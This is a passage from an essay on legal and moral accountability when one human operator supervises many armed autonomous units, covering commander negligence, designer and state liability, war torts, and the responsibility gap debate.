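| The ratio exceeded an official limit, but the commander expected no unlawful attack | Dereliction of duty or disobeying an order, and perhaps negligent homicide under national law |
| Nothing about the overload, because the commander never read the test results | Dereliction, if the commander had a duty to read them |

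The written rules matter a great deal in the last two situations. If the force has set no limit and required no test, the commander can argue that nobody defined the duty they are accused of neglecting.

### West's account of "appropriate care"

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, offers "appropriate care" as a standard for judging the commander's decision. The phrase comes from a non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States drafted in 2023 and that 54 states had endorsed by the time West wrote. West acknowledges that it is not a term in the law of war or international criminal law. She takes it to require conscious decisions for the particular situation, informed by how the system works, the training people have received, the target, the surroundings and the law.

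After an incident, West would ask whether the commander reasonably understood how the weapon operated, whether they authorised it in a way consistent with its intended use and the law of war, and whether they met their duties as a commander when it malfunctioned or a subordinate misused it. If any answer is no and a war crime resulted, she considers the commander directly or indirectly liable.

West does not discuss the ratio of operators to units, but her questions apply easily to it. Understanding how the weapon operates should include knowing how much human attention it needs. A commander may know the software's error rate and still fail to take appropriate care by assuming that an operator supervising twenty units will catch the errors. West also lists information that a commander needs before relying on AI to choose targets, such as how well it recognises civilians and how recent its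 data are. When the commander relies on an operator to check the targets, the list should include how many targets the operator can check.

West's conclusion that existing law leaves no accountability gap is less convincing. Her test makes the commander liable only if a war crime follows, and an overloaded operator may not have committed one. Assigning too many units is a human fault, unlike the faultless malfunction that she rightly says is not a crime. An excessive ratio of units to operators therefore supports Bo's view that accountability for war crimes needs rethinking, since it can be hard to convict the commander of a war crime even when the commander was plainly careless.

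### An offence of negligent deployment

Lawmakers could instead punish the commander's own carelessness. An offence of negligent deployment might cover a commander who sends out armed units without taking reasonable care to ensure that their supervisors can do their job. The prosecution would have to prove what the commander should have checked and what safer arrangement was available, but would not need to prove that the operator committed a crime.

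National laws already contain parts of this. The offence of dereliction of duty can apply to a commander as well as an operator. Germany's code of international crimes punishes negligent supervision by a military commander with up to three years in prison, but only if a subordinate commits one of the code's crimes. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Command responsibility and failure to act* states that countries have a duty to make a commander's failure to act punishable in their own law.

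Spadaro objects to extending command responsibility to cases where no human subordinate committed a crime, because it would make people criminally liable for negligence simply because they were supposed to be in control. That conflicts with the principle of no punishment without personal fault. This is a good reason not to convict a careless commander of the same war crime as someone who deliberately attacked civilians. The objection is weaker against a lesser offence with its own name and sentence, provided the prosecution has to prove what the commander personally did wrong.

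Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the offence requires a death. If it does not, prosecutors could act after a dangerous mission that harmed nobody, but they might also second-guess ordinary staffing decisions. Requiring a death would avoid many minor cases, although two commanders who took the same risk could then be treated very differently because of luck. A sensible compromise would be to leave the ratio of units to supervisors to military discipline and reserve the criminal offence for gross negligence that contributes to a death or serious injury.

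Even with that offence, prosecutors could charge the wrong officer. A captain may have one operator for twenty units because a general promised that one would be enough. If the captain asked for a second operator and took the available precautions, the prosecutor should look at what the general knew when refusing the request.

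## What designers, approving officials and the state answer for

A general who refuses a captain's request for a second operator may be relying on decisions other people made years earlier. Engineers chose the identification threshold, and testers reported that one soldier could supervise twenty units. A buyer wrote that number into the contract and a minister approved the system for use, but none of these people gave an order on the day a unit destroyed the bus.

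Designers, approving officials and the state gain influence as the number of units per operator rises. On the earlier figures for review load, one operator can complete at most 13 careful reviews in the 20 minutes it takes each unit to find a target. That is plenty for four units. With twenty units, at least seven targets get no careful review, and with a hundred, at least 87. In veto or delegated mode, whether those targets are attacked depends mostly on the software's settings, and therefore on whoever chose those settings.

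A setting also affects far more attacks than one operator does. Suppose a force makes 5,000 attacks in a year, and lowering the identification threshold raises the share that are wrongful from 1% to 2%. Whoever lowered the threshold has added 50 wrongful attacks, probably without seeing a picture of any of them.

### What each person should do

| Person | What careful work involves | Most likely consequence of carelessness |
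|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Base the default threshold on measured error rates, design alerts that a busy operator can answer, and report known faults | Dismissal, or a lawsuit against the employer |
| Tester | Test the system at the full ratio, with civilians who are hard to tell from fighters | Discipline for a soldier or official, contract penalties for a company |
| Weapons reviewer | Advise whether the force can lawfully use the weapon in the way it intends | Discipline or removal from the post |
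| Buyer | Specify a ratio that the tests support, and budget for enough operators | Discipline or removal from the post |
| Minister | Read the test and review findings, and set limits when approving the system | Loss of office |

Most of these duties come from contracts, regulations and professional standards. According to *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026), manufacturers of autonomous weapons do not usually owe a legal duty of care to the forces that use them or to potential victims. Even a legal duty may not help the victims. In the United States, a company that knowingly bills the government using false test results can owe three times the government's loss, but the bus passengers' families receive none of it.

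### Why criminal convictions are unlikely

An engineer who deliberately programs a unit to attack civilians can be guilty of a war crime. So can people who conspire to use a weapon they know is dangerous. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a weapon's false alarms, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises a strike. A court could convict all three as joint perpetrators if they share a plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime and each makes an essential contribution.

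An ordinary engineer would more probably face a charge of *aiding and abetting*, which means helping someone else commit a crime. The help can come long before the crime and far from it, as long as it has a substantial effect on the crime. A long delay is therefore mainly a practical problem, because staff leave, companies update their software, and records disappear.

The engineer's state of mind is a greater obstacle. The Rome Statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Other international courts have found it sufficient that the helper knew they were assisting a crime. An engineer who knows only that the software is wrong in 2% of attacks probably meets neither standard. Coco notes that inadequate testing is usually negligence, which is not enough for a war crime.

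There must also be a crime to assist, and an operator who honestly mistook the bus for a tank has not committed one.

Prosecutors may find it easier to connect a setting to a particular attack. Suppose the confidence threshold was 0.7 and the unit logged a bus as a rocket launcher with a confidence of 0.75. A threshold of 0.8 would have prevented the attack, but this does not prove what the engineer knew. When the fault lies in the training images, which may come from many sources, it can be hard even to identify whose decision caused the mistake.

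An engineer who hides a known fault has a weaker defence. Suppose tests show that the software labels every bus with a roof rack as a rocket launcher, and the engineer deletes the results, knowing that the force is about to use the units on a road full of such buses. That knowledge could amount to practical certainty that civilians will die, and the operator's innocence would not necessarily protect the engineer. Few cases will be as clear. Coco considers whether negligence should be enough to make people who design or deploy these systems criminally liable, but a specific offence of concealing safety results would be easier to justify than convicting a careless programmer of a war crime.

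Ministers who approve a system are also hard to convict. The Rome Statute requires that civilian superiors knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, which is harder to prove than the "should have known" standard for military commanders. As with commanders, a report that operators are overloaded is mainly a warning of mistakes rather than crimes.

Prosecutors may therefore turn to the person nearest the accident. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, Bo discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was allegedly watching television on a mobile device. Investigators faulted both the driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, although Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

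### Suing the manufacturer

Rethinking SLIC points out that victims who sue have the advantage of not having to prove a criminal state of mind. According to the Asser Institute, Bo thinks that civil, product or state liability will often suit harm by autonomous systems better than criminal law. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product. A lawyer might argue that an alert was defective because an operator with twenty units could not answer it in time, or that the company failed to warn the buyer that it had tested the system with only four.

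*Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers among the obstacles to such claims. In the United States, this immunity comes largely from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because an escape hatch would not open under water. A manufacturer is protected from a design claim if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that only the manufacturer knew about.

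On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court limited this protection for contractors. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, had sued the contractor Fluor after one of its employees carried out a suicide bombing at a base in Afghanistan. He argued that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as the army required. The court allowed the claim to continue by six votes to three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) protects a contractor only when its conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision".

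The wording of the contract is therefore very important. If the army orders a system with one operator for twenty units and the company delivers it, the company can argue that the ratio was the army's decision. The government is immune from most American negligence claims over combat, so the victims may have nobody to sue. But if the company promised alerts that would work with twenty units and supplied ones that failed, *Hencely* gives the victims a better argument.

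Foreign civilians would still face a difficult precedent. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed claims over Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down, including claims against companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. The court held that neither the navy nor the manufacturers owed a duty of care to people the military fired on in an authorised action, even by mistake. Hencely was a soldier injured by a contractor's employee, so his case did not settle what a manufacturer owes people killed by its weapons.

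Congress could also restore broader immunity. The three dissenting judges feared that such lawsuits would expose sensitive documents and interfere with the government's ability to wage war. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their risks and prices. A higher price might be useful if it made the buyer ask why the company would not guarantee its system when one operator supervises twenty units.

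### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that states must make this determination before use. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The duty to review under Article 36 belongs to the state, and a reviewer does not commit a war crime merely by giving bad advice.

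A review is also narrower than a safety inspection. Crootof (2022), in *The Case for War Torts*, explains that a review assesses whether a force can use the weapon lawfully and doesn't set an objective safety standard. A unit might pass because a soldier supervising only that unit could use it lawfully, even though the army plans to have that soldier supervise twenty.

Reviewers should therefore treat the ratio of units to operators and the control mode as part of the method of warfare. They might approve up to four units per operator in towns and ten at sea, and require a new review before the force exceeds either limit or changes from approval mode to veto mode. Article 36 is broad enough to support this, but states have not agreed that a higher ratio requires another review.

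Outsiders can rarely check what reviewers considered. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes that panels including an independent AI expert and a specialist in the law of war review autonomous cyber weapons. The panels would deposit their findings with the Red Cross within 90 days of the system being ready. The same procedure could work for unmanned combat units, but many states would refuse to hand over findings that reveal a weapon's weaknesses. A confidential report to a parliamentary committee may be more realistic.

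Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, wants states to hold people accountable for failed reviews. This is fair if a reviewer ignored evidence that operators were overloaded. If the developers withheld that evidence, the investigator should examine their conduct instead.

### What the state owes

State responsibility avoids many of these difficulties because it does not depend on anyone's guilt. Under the articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs, including the armed forces, to the state. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

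A machine's autonomy makes little difference to whether its actions are attributed to the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* explains that if a military command fields an autonomous system, it does not matter who or what carried out the action. Private engineers are not normally state organs, so their mistakes are not automatically attributed to the state, but the state is still responsible for its own decisions to accept and use their software.

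The breach is harder to prove. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it can be difficult to tell whether an unintended harmful incident violates the law of war. According to the US military's legal manual, which Crootof quotes, mistakes and accidents in an attack do not by themselves breach the duty to take precautions. A state could therefore admit that its unit destroyed the bus and still deny that it owes anything.

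A high ratio makes that denial less convincing. Suppose the army's testers found that one operator could review the targets of four units, a buyer never saw their report, and a commander gave one operator twenty units although other operators were available. Each may have an excuse, but the state would struggle to argue that it did everything feasible. The law is less clear about how to combine their failures. Bo and colleagues note that it may be hard to establish which official committed which breach, and how several breaches are connected.

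A state that has broken the law must make reparation, such as compensation or an apology, but it normally owes this to another state. Abraham (2019) points out in *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs* that the money may then go to rebuilding infrastructure rather than to the people who were hurt. Crootof adds that governments regularly sign away their citizens' claims in peace treaties. If a state kills its own citizens in a civil war, there may be no other state to claim on their behalf.

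There are exceptions. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to compensate a woman whose relatives died when its forces bombed a Chechen village. Russia has since left the court's jurisdiction. In December 2025 European states opened for signature a treaty that would create a claims commission, but only for the war in Ukraine.

### Crootof's war torts

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof wants to make compensation a regular part of the law of war. In *War Torts* (2016), she compares autonomous weapons with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents led courts to develop modern tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs. She defines *war torts* as serious violations of the law of war for which states are responsible, whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

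For autonomous weapons, she proposes *strict liability*, which would make the state pay without proof that anyone was careless. The state could defend itself by showing that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. A special tribunal could hear the claims, and independent representatives could bring cases for victims who lack the money or political support to do so.

Crootof argues that strict liability would also discourage states from using the weapons too often. Suppose a state takes every reasonable precaution and its units still wrongly kill one civilian in every hundred attacks. After 10,000 attacks, it would owe compensation for about a hundred deaths under strict liability, but nothing if it were liable only for negligence. This matters especially when one operator supervises many units, since one reason for adding units is to make more attacks.

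The incentive works only if the state has to pay enough for each death. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the United States paid families $6,000 for each person killed. For Iran Air Flight 655, it paid $61.8 million, or about $250,000 for each of the 248 Iranian victims. If an extra operator costs $200,000 a year and prevents one death a year, a government interested only in money would hire the operator if it had to pay $250,000 per death, but not if it had to pay $6,000.

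A rule limited to autonomous weapons would also tempt states to keep a human nominally in control. If an operator approved attacks by a hundred units without looking at them, the state could still argue that a human chose each target. Crootof's 2022 proposal largely avoids this problem because it covers civilian harm in armed conflict generally, including harm from lawful attacks. But it would cost much more, and states would be less likely to accept it.

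### Objections to war torts

Abraham's main objection is that strict liability separates compensation from the law of war. He sees a civilian death in a lawful attack as a loss but not a wrong. He would let civilians sue in ordinary domestic courts when the attacker broke the law of war. He also notes that no international court has jurisdiction over such claims against every state.

In *Avoid or compensate*, Ronen expects liability for lawful harm to disrupt the balance between military needs and civilian protection. The duty to take feasible precautions works rather like a negligence rule, because a state that takes proper care and launches a proportionate attack has done nothing wrong. If the state has to pay the same amount for lawful and unlawful harm, the payment no longer shows whether it broke the law.

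This objection is fair, but Abraham's alternative would place a heavy burden on the victims. To prove that the operator was overloaded, the bus passengers' families would need logs and test results that only the army has. A reasonable compromise would be to presume a breach whenever an operator supervised more units than the force had tested, and let the state prove that it had still taken feasible precautions.

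Governments also argue that liability would make armed forces too cautious, but a state may have reasons for restricting claims that have little to do with how its soldiers fight. *Tort Liability, Combatant Activities, and the Question of Overdeterrence* finds that the motives of Israeli state actors changed with the conflict, as officials came to view the Palestinian civilian population as an enemy.

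In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) propose a simpler scheme, modelled on the American programme that has compensated military contractors for war injuries since the Second World War. States would pay any civilian harmed by their military operations. A state could start such a scheme without waiting for an international tribunal, but it could also end the scheme when the payments became inconvenient.

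### What compensation leaves unanswered

The United States compensated the families of those killed on Flight 655 without admitting fault or waiting for an agreed explanation, and the navy did not publicly punish anyone. The payment did not settle what went wrong. Crootof writes that the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, whereas the researchers who ran the West Point experiment say that the system was right and the crew overruled it.

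State liability can therefore provide compensation even when no individual is held responsible. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats state and individual responsibility as complementary, and paying the families should not prevent a court martial or a prosecution. The public may still learn nothing, because, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out, attributing an attack to the state does not require the government to show a legislature or an independent body the record of who authorised it.

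If the treasury pays compensation, the office that chose to assign twenty units to each operator may save on salaries without paying for the resulting deaths. Charging compensation to that office's budget, and sending it the findings of each investigation, would give it a reason to pay for a second operator.

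## Whether anyone is morally to blame

A government can compensate the families of the bus passengers while everyone involved in the strike denies doing anything wrong. The operator was watching another unit, the commander had no second operator to send, and the engineer had disclosed the software's error rate. If all of them are right, nobody deserves blame for the deaths. Some philosophers think armies should not use weapons that lead to this result.

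### Control and knowledge

A person who causes a death is not necessarily to blame for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) sets out the usual conditions for blame: the person must know the particular facts, be free to decide, and have real alternatives.

Ignorance is an excuse only if the person is not to blame for being ignorant. A drunk driver who never saw the pedestrian is still to blame for the accident, because they chose to drink before driving. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses this example to show how blame for an accident can trace back to an earlier decision.

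Suppose two operators each miss the alert about the bus. One had muted the alerts because they were annoying, and the other was carefully reviewing another unit's target. Only the first is to blame for not knowing about the bus. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on people who work with drone swarms, recommends distinguishing between overload, culpable violations and reasonable disagreements about the rules. An organisation that makes these distinctions is less likely to pick a scapegoat or attribute the failure entirely to the system.

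How guilty an operator feels is a poor guide to whether they are morally to blame. Longo cites research in which operators felt "tragic remorse" although they had broken no procedure and nobody held them responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Normally, the manufacturer answers for a machine's defects and the operator for its use, because the manual describes what the machine will do. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails when a machine changes its own rules while it works. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control a particular action of such a machine, so he argues that it would be unjust to hold either responsible for it. He does not expect society to give up these machines, so he concludes that there is a responsibility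 gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and argues as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. It is unfair to blame the programmers if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
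3. It is unfair to blame the commander if the machine really chose its own target, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because that would require being able to punish it, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a matter of respect. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, and he makes a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines.

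The first premise is open to doubt. Suppose one weapon wrongly kills five people and someone is always to blame, while another wrongly kills two and nobody is to blame. Most people living nearby would prefer the second. Sparrow could reply that an army that cannot identify who is responsible will find it harder to prevent the next atrocity. That is a good reason to want someone to answer for each death, but its force depends on the facts, and it would not justify a ban in every case.

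The third premise fits most current units poorly. Sparrow compares the weapons of his time to long-range artillery. He thinks the responsibility gap arises only when a machine resembles a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to control but not mature enough to be responsible. The Swedish drone that ranked targets by criteria people had set is closer to artillery. A large AI model that plans a mission from a one-sentence instruction is harder to predict, but the person who gives the instruction can know this beforehand.

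### A human who is present but overloaded

Sparrow expected that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for some time, until faster combat and vulnerable radio links pushed people out of the decision. A high ratio of units to operators can bring the problem back while a human is still at the screen. On the earlier figures, an operator with twenty units lacks the time to review all the targets that appear every 20 minutes and leaves at least seven unreviewed. The operator cannot find out in time what those targets are, and so lacks the knowledge that blame requires.

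Matthias describes a similar case in which a NASA technician is driving a rover on Mars by remote control when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody would blame the technician. An overloaded operator is in much the same position, but unlike the sandstorm, the overload results from someone's decision about how many units one operator supervises.

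He also notes that if an expert could check every diagnosis by a cancer-detecting machine, nobody would need the machine. Armies are similarly tempted to employ too few operators to review every target, because hiring enough would remove much of the saving that made a high ratio of units to operators attractive.

Longo therefore rejects the idea that a nominal supervisor closes the responsibility gap. Effective supervisors need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator supervising twenty units may have a working stop button and good intentions but still know nothing about the bus.

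Longo also draws on Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), who distinguish four gaps. All four can appear when one operator supervises twenty units.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with twenty units |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Each person reasonably relied on someone else to prevent the overload |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision | The operator never looked at the bus |
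| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens | The army keeps the ratio and the logs secret |
| Active responsibility | Anyone aware, able and motivated to prevent the harm | Nobody had the job of checking that the operator could keep up |

Blaming the commander would fill only the first gap. The families might still not learn why the unit attacked the bus, and another commander might give one soldier the same number of units to supervise the next day.

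But overload is easier to foresee than the behaviour of a learning machine, because a simple calculation predicts it before launch. Knowing an error rate can make a decision reckless, morally as well as legally. Matthias considers such statistics useless for assigning responsibility, since a low error rate does not rule out an error in a particular case, but recklessness does not require foreseeing the particular error. A commander who sends units into a busy town can foresee that some of the unreviewed targets will be civilian vehicles, even if he or she cannot foresee that this bus will be one of them.

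### Blaming the commander for taking the risk

According to Sparrow, armed forces prefer to say that the commander accepts the risk by deploying the weapon, just as an officer who orders artillery fire answers for a shell that lands off target. Sparrow objects that this treats a machine's choice as mere poor aim, and may mean punishing officers for something they did not control.

The commander can deserve blame for sending twenty units with one operator, because they controlled that decision. They should not be blamed as though they had ordered an attack on a bus.

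Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an office-holder agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of the post. Victims' families would then at least know whom to ask for an explanation. However, agreeing to take the blame does not make a person deserve it. Punishing a careful officer who signed such an agreement and had bad luck would be unjust, even though the officer had accepted the terms. A force might also ask the operator to sign, even though the operator has the least power to change how many units each soldier supervises.

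Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had told a mental-health team that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had written on a form that he had no other interests. Schieman argues that Green's leaders were to blame for leaving him on duty, and would have been negligent even if he had killed nobody. Commanders must also judge what a weapon is fit to do and restrict its use to that. For example, the US Navy's Captor mine released a torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. Nobody approved each attack, but commanders decided when and where to lay the mines.

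This reasoning applies well to a commander who knows that an operator cannot keep up. But unlike Green, who knew exactly what he was doing and was himself to blame, an overloaded operator may have done nothing wrong, in which case the leaders' failure may be the only fault.

Schieman accepts that commanders may find his standard unfair, and answers "so much the worse for fairness". This concedes a good deal to Sparrow, who concluded that autonomous weapons would be unfair either to their victims or to the officers held responsible. Schieman is more troubled by how much commanders will have to foresee and understand, and by how many people may share the blame for what machines do on their behalf. Having one operator supervise many units adds to the commander's burden, because the commander has to understand the operator's limits as well as the software's.

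### Joint responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* that several people can be jointly responsible for an outcome even if none of them did the whole job alone. In his example, a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts confirm this from drone video, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each is responsible for their own act and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

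Institutions can also create new responsibilities. If an army makes one officer responsible for keeping the number of units per supervisor within tested limits, that officer acquires a moral duty and can deserve blame for neglecting it.

Miller's definition of joint action requires people to pursue a shared aim while relying on one another. A drone crew fits this definition well, but an engineer who set a threshold three years earlier fits it less well. Miller does count designers who knew of the dangers, and people who jointly fail to act, among those responsible, but how to divide the blame among them is a separate question.

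Miller would ban weapons that nobody can override after launch. Where approval mode works, he prefers it. He thinks veto mode may be acceptable in three situations:

- People have enough time and information to judge each attack and stop it.
- Too many attackers arrive at once for anyone to judge each of them, but people can stop the whole defence at any time, and no civilians are present.
- A single attacker threatens massive harm to civilians, and nobody has time to make an informed judgement, even though the response may endanger some civilians nearby.

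He describes the last two as dilemmas to be resolved according to what is at stake. Twenty units defending warships against a mass air attack could fit the second. Twenty units hunting for vehicles in a town fit none of them, because the operator cannot judge every target, civilians are present, and no massive attack is imminent. By these conditions, it was wrong to launch the mission that killed the bus passengers.

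Jamming is an obvious reason to design a weapon without an override, though Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would do so when they could include one. Under the ban, a jammed unit would always have to abandon its attack, and some armies will consider that too great a disadvantage.

### When an institution chooses badly

In the 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that any accountability gap is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice". On this view, leaders exercise control before launch, through testing, limits and authorisation, and responsibility lies with those who hold authority. Filler warns that AI can become a "moral car wash" in which leaders come to see a killing as technically authorised rather than as something they chose. An overloaded operator can have the same effect, because leaders can point out that a human approved every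 strike.

Filler's claim is more convincing about the ratio of units to operators, which people can test and change, than about learning software, which may surprise even a careful institution. Still, an institution can choose badly even if none of its members does. In the earlier example, a failed control station's units pass automatically to another operator, and nobody has chosen the doubled ratio. The army should have noticed how the commander's ratio and the engineer's transfer rule would combine, but any individual may deserve little blame until someone sees the problem and ignores it.

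### Tracking and tracing

If blame requires control, the term "meaningful human control" needs a testable definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, building on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when it results from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and the weapon together as one such process.

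*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. In one example, software learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Targeting software has the same defect if it recognises rocket launchers but would also attack a bus with a roof rack.

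*Tracing* means that someone who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and their own role in producing those effects. *Meaningful human control (2021)*, a later paper on developing such systems, describes this as a "proper moral and technical understanding" by at least one relevant person.

A system can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers or lawmakers, so the operator does not have to look at every target. A hundred units at sea might meet this condition if their software reliably distinguished warships from fishing boats and they all stopped when ordered to. The condition is much harder to meet in a town. Seumas Miller argues that software cannot recognise innocence or surrender as such, and can only rely on substitutes such as whether a person is carrying a weapon. When the substitute is misleading, a human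 has to notice, and this operator has time to look at only 13 of 20 targets.

The same ratio can therefore pass the tracking test in approval mode, as long as the operator does not approve targets blindly, but fail it in veto mode, where the other seven attacks go ahead unreviewed.

Tracing can fail because different people hold different parts of the necessary knowledge. The engineer knows about the fault with roof racks but not that one operator will supervise twenty units, while the commander knows the ratio but has never heard of the fault. The operator may know the ratio is too high without knowing which mistakes to look for. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (2021)* sets a demanding standard for operators, who should know the weapon's characteristics, be sure that it suits the surroundings, and have reliable enough information to make a conscious decision.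 No one in this example meets that standard, even though together they know enough to have prevented the attack.

A system can also pass the tracing test and still be dangerous. If a commander understands exactly why twenty units are too many and sends them anyway, the commander can be blamed, but the bus passengers are no safer. Tracking does more to protect the victims, so an army needs both tracking and tracing.

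Tracing responsibility can also lead away from the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a thought experiment in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. Responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who forced the choice. An operator who can answer only one of two alerts before both units fire is in a position similar to Jim's.

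### Due care and the risk to soldiers

Just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, has long allowed soldiers to cause civilian deaths that they foresee but do not intend, if the deaths are proportionate to the military aim. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm and accept some risk to themselves in doing so.

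Walzer cites an example from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards and his comrades had to throw bombs into cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. They shouted a warning beforehand in case civilians were inside, which gave any Germans a chance to shoot first. At one cellar nobody answered, and the men were about to throw their bombs when a young woman called out. Walzer does not require soldiers to accept so much risk that the mission would almost certainly fail.

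The Israeli writers Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put more weight on soldiers' lives. They argued in 2005 that a state should put its own soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians who are near terrorists and outside its control. Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care with these civilians as they would with their own fellow citizens.

Unmanned units remove much of the disagreement over how much risk soldiers should take to protect civilians. If a unit flies lower for a better look and the enemy shoots it down, the army loses only a machine. Even someone who puts soldiers' safety first should usually accept that loss to avoid killing civilians. The exception is when soldiers on the ground need the unit's help and every minute of delay puts them in danger. An army that uses unmanned units to keep its soldiers safe, but assigns each supervisor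 so many that nobody checks the targets, gets the benefit without taking due care.

In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to defensive attack when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, and that soldiers cannot pass that responsibility to their state. In one of his examples, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and heads towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other escape, because the driver, though not blameworthy, chose an activity that carries a small risk of killing someone.

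Liability of this kind is different from blame, but the example is useful for thinking about an operator. Like the driver, someone who agrees to supervise armed units accepts a risk to others. If there are too many units for one person to supervise, that risk is much greater and easier to foresee than the driver's. Ignorance and pressure from superiors can reduce the operator's blame, but they don't make it right to accept that many units.

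Walzer and McMahan also disagree about which orders a soldier should question. Walzer holds soldiers responsible for how they fight, but generally not for whether their country's war is just. McMahan argues that soldiers on an unjust side normally do wrong even when they attack only enemy soldiers. If he is right, supervising fewer units would not make an operator's part in an unjust war acceptable.

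### Refusing a ratio

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check beforehand whether their working environment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision can be responsible because of that failure. By the same reasoning, an operator should check before the mission whether careful reviews will be possible. Pilots also rely on engineers and inspectors, and an operator may likewise rely on the army's tests unless there is reason to doubt them.

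If there is good reason to think that due care will be impossible, the operator may morally refuse to supervise that many units, because a soldier's promise to obey cannot include a promise to let machines kill people whom nobody has checked. The law might not protect that refusal, since an order to supervise twenty units is not obviously criminal.

Whether the operator must refuse depends partly on what else they can do. They can report the problem, ask for approval mode or another operator, or keep some units on the ground. In veto mode, they may also be able to stop every attack they have not reviewed. If they reviewed nine targets and stopped the other eleven attacks, the army would miss some lawful targets, but the operator could take due care while supervising twenty units. An operator who has this option but lets the unreviewed attacks proceed has a much weaker excuse than one without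 it.

If the commander forbids such measures in a crowded town, the operator should normally refuse. The operator cannot fully justify obeying by saying that someone else would take over, since that person would also have to decide whether to obey. But if the commander would respond to a refusal by launching the same units in delegated mode, the operator might protect more people by staying and stopping the worst attacks.

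Filler adds that refusing can also lead to deaths. A commander who rejects a more precise AI system for a slower or less discriminating human process may cause avoidable civilian deaths. An operator who refuses to supervise twenty defensive units while missiles approach a city may leave its residents unprotected. If the airspace is clear of civilian aircraft, agreeing to supervise them all may be the more careful choice.

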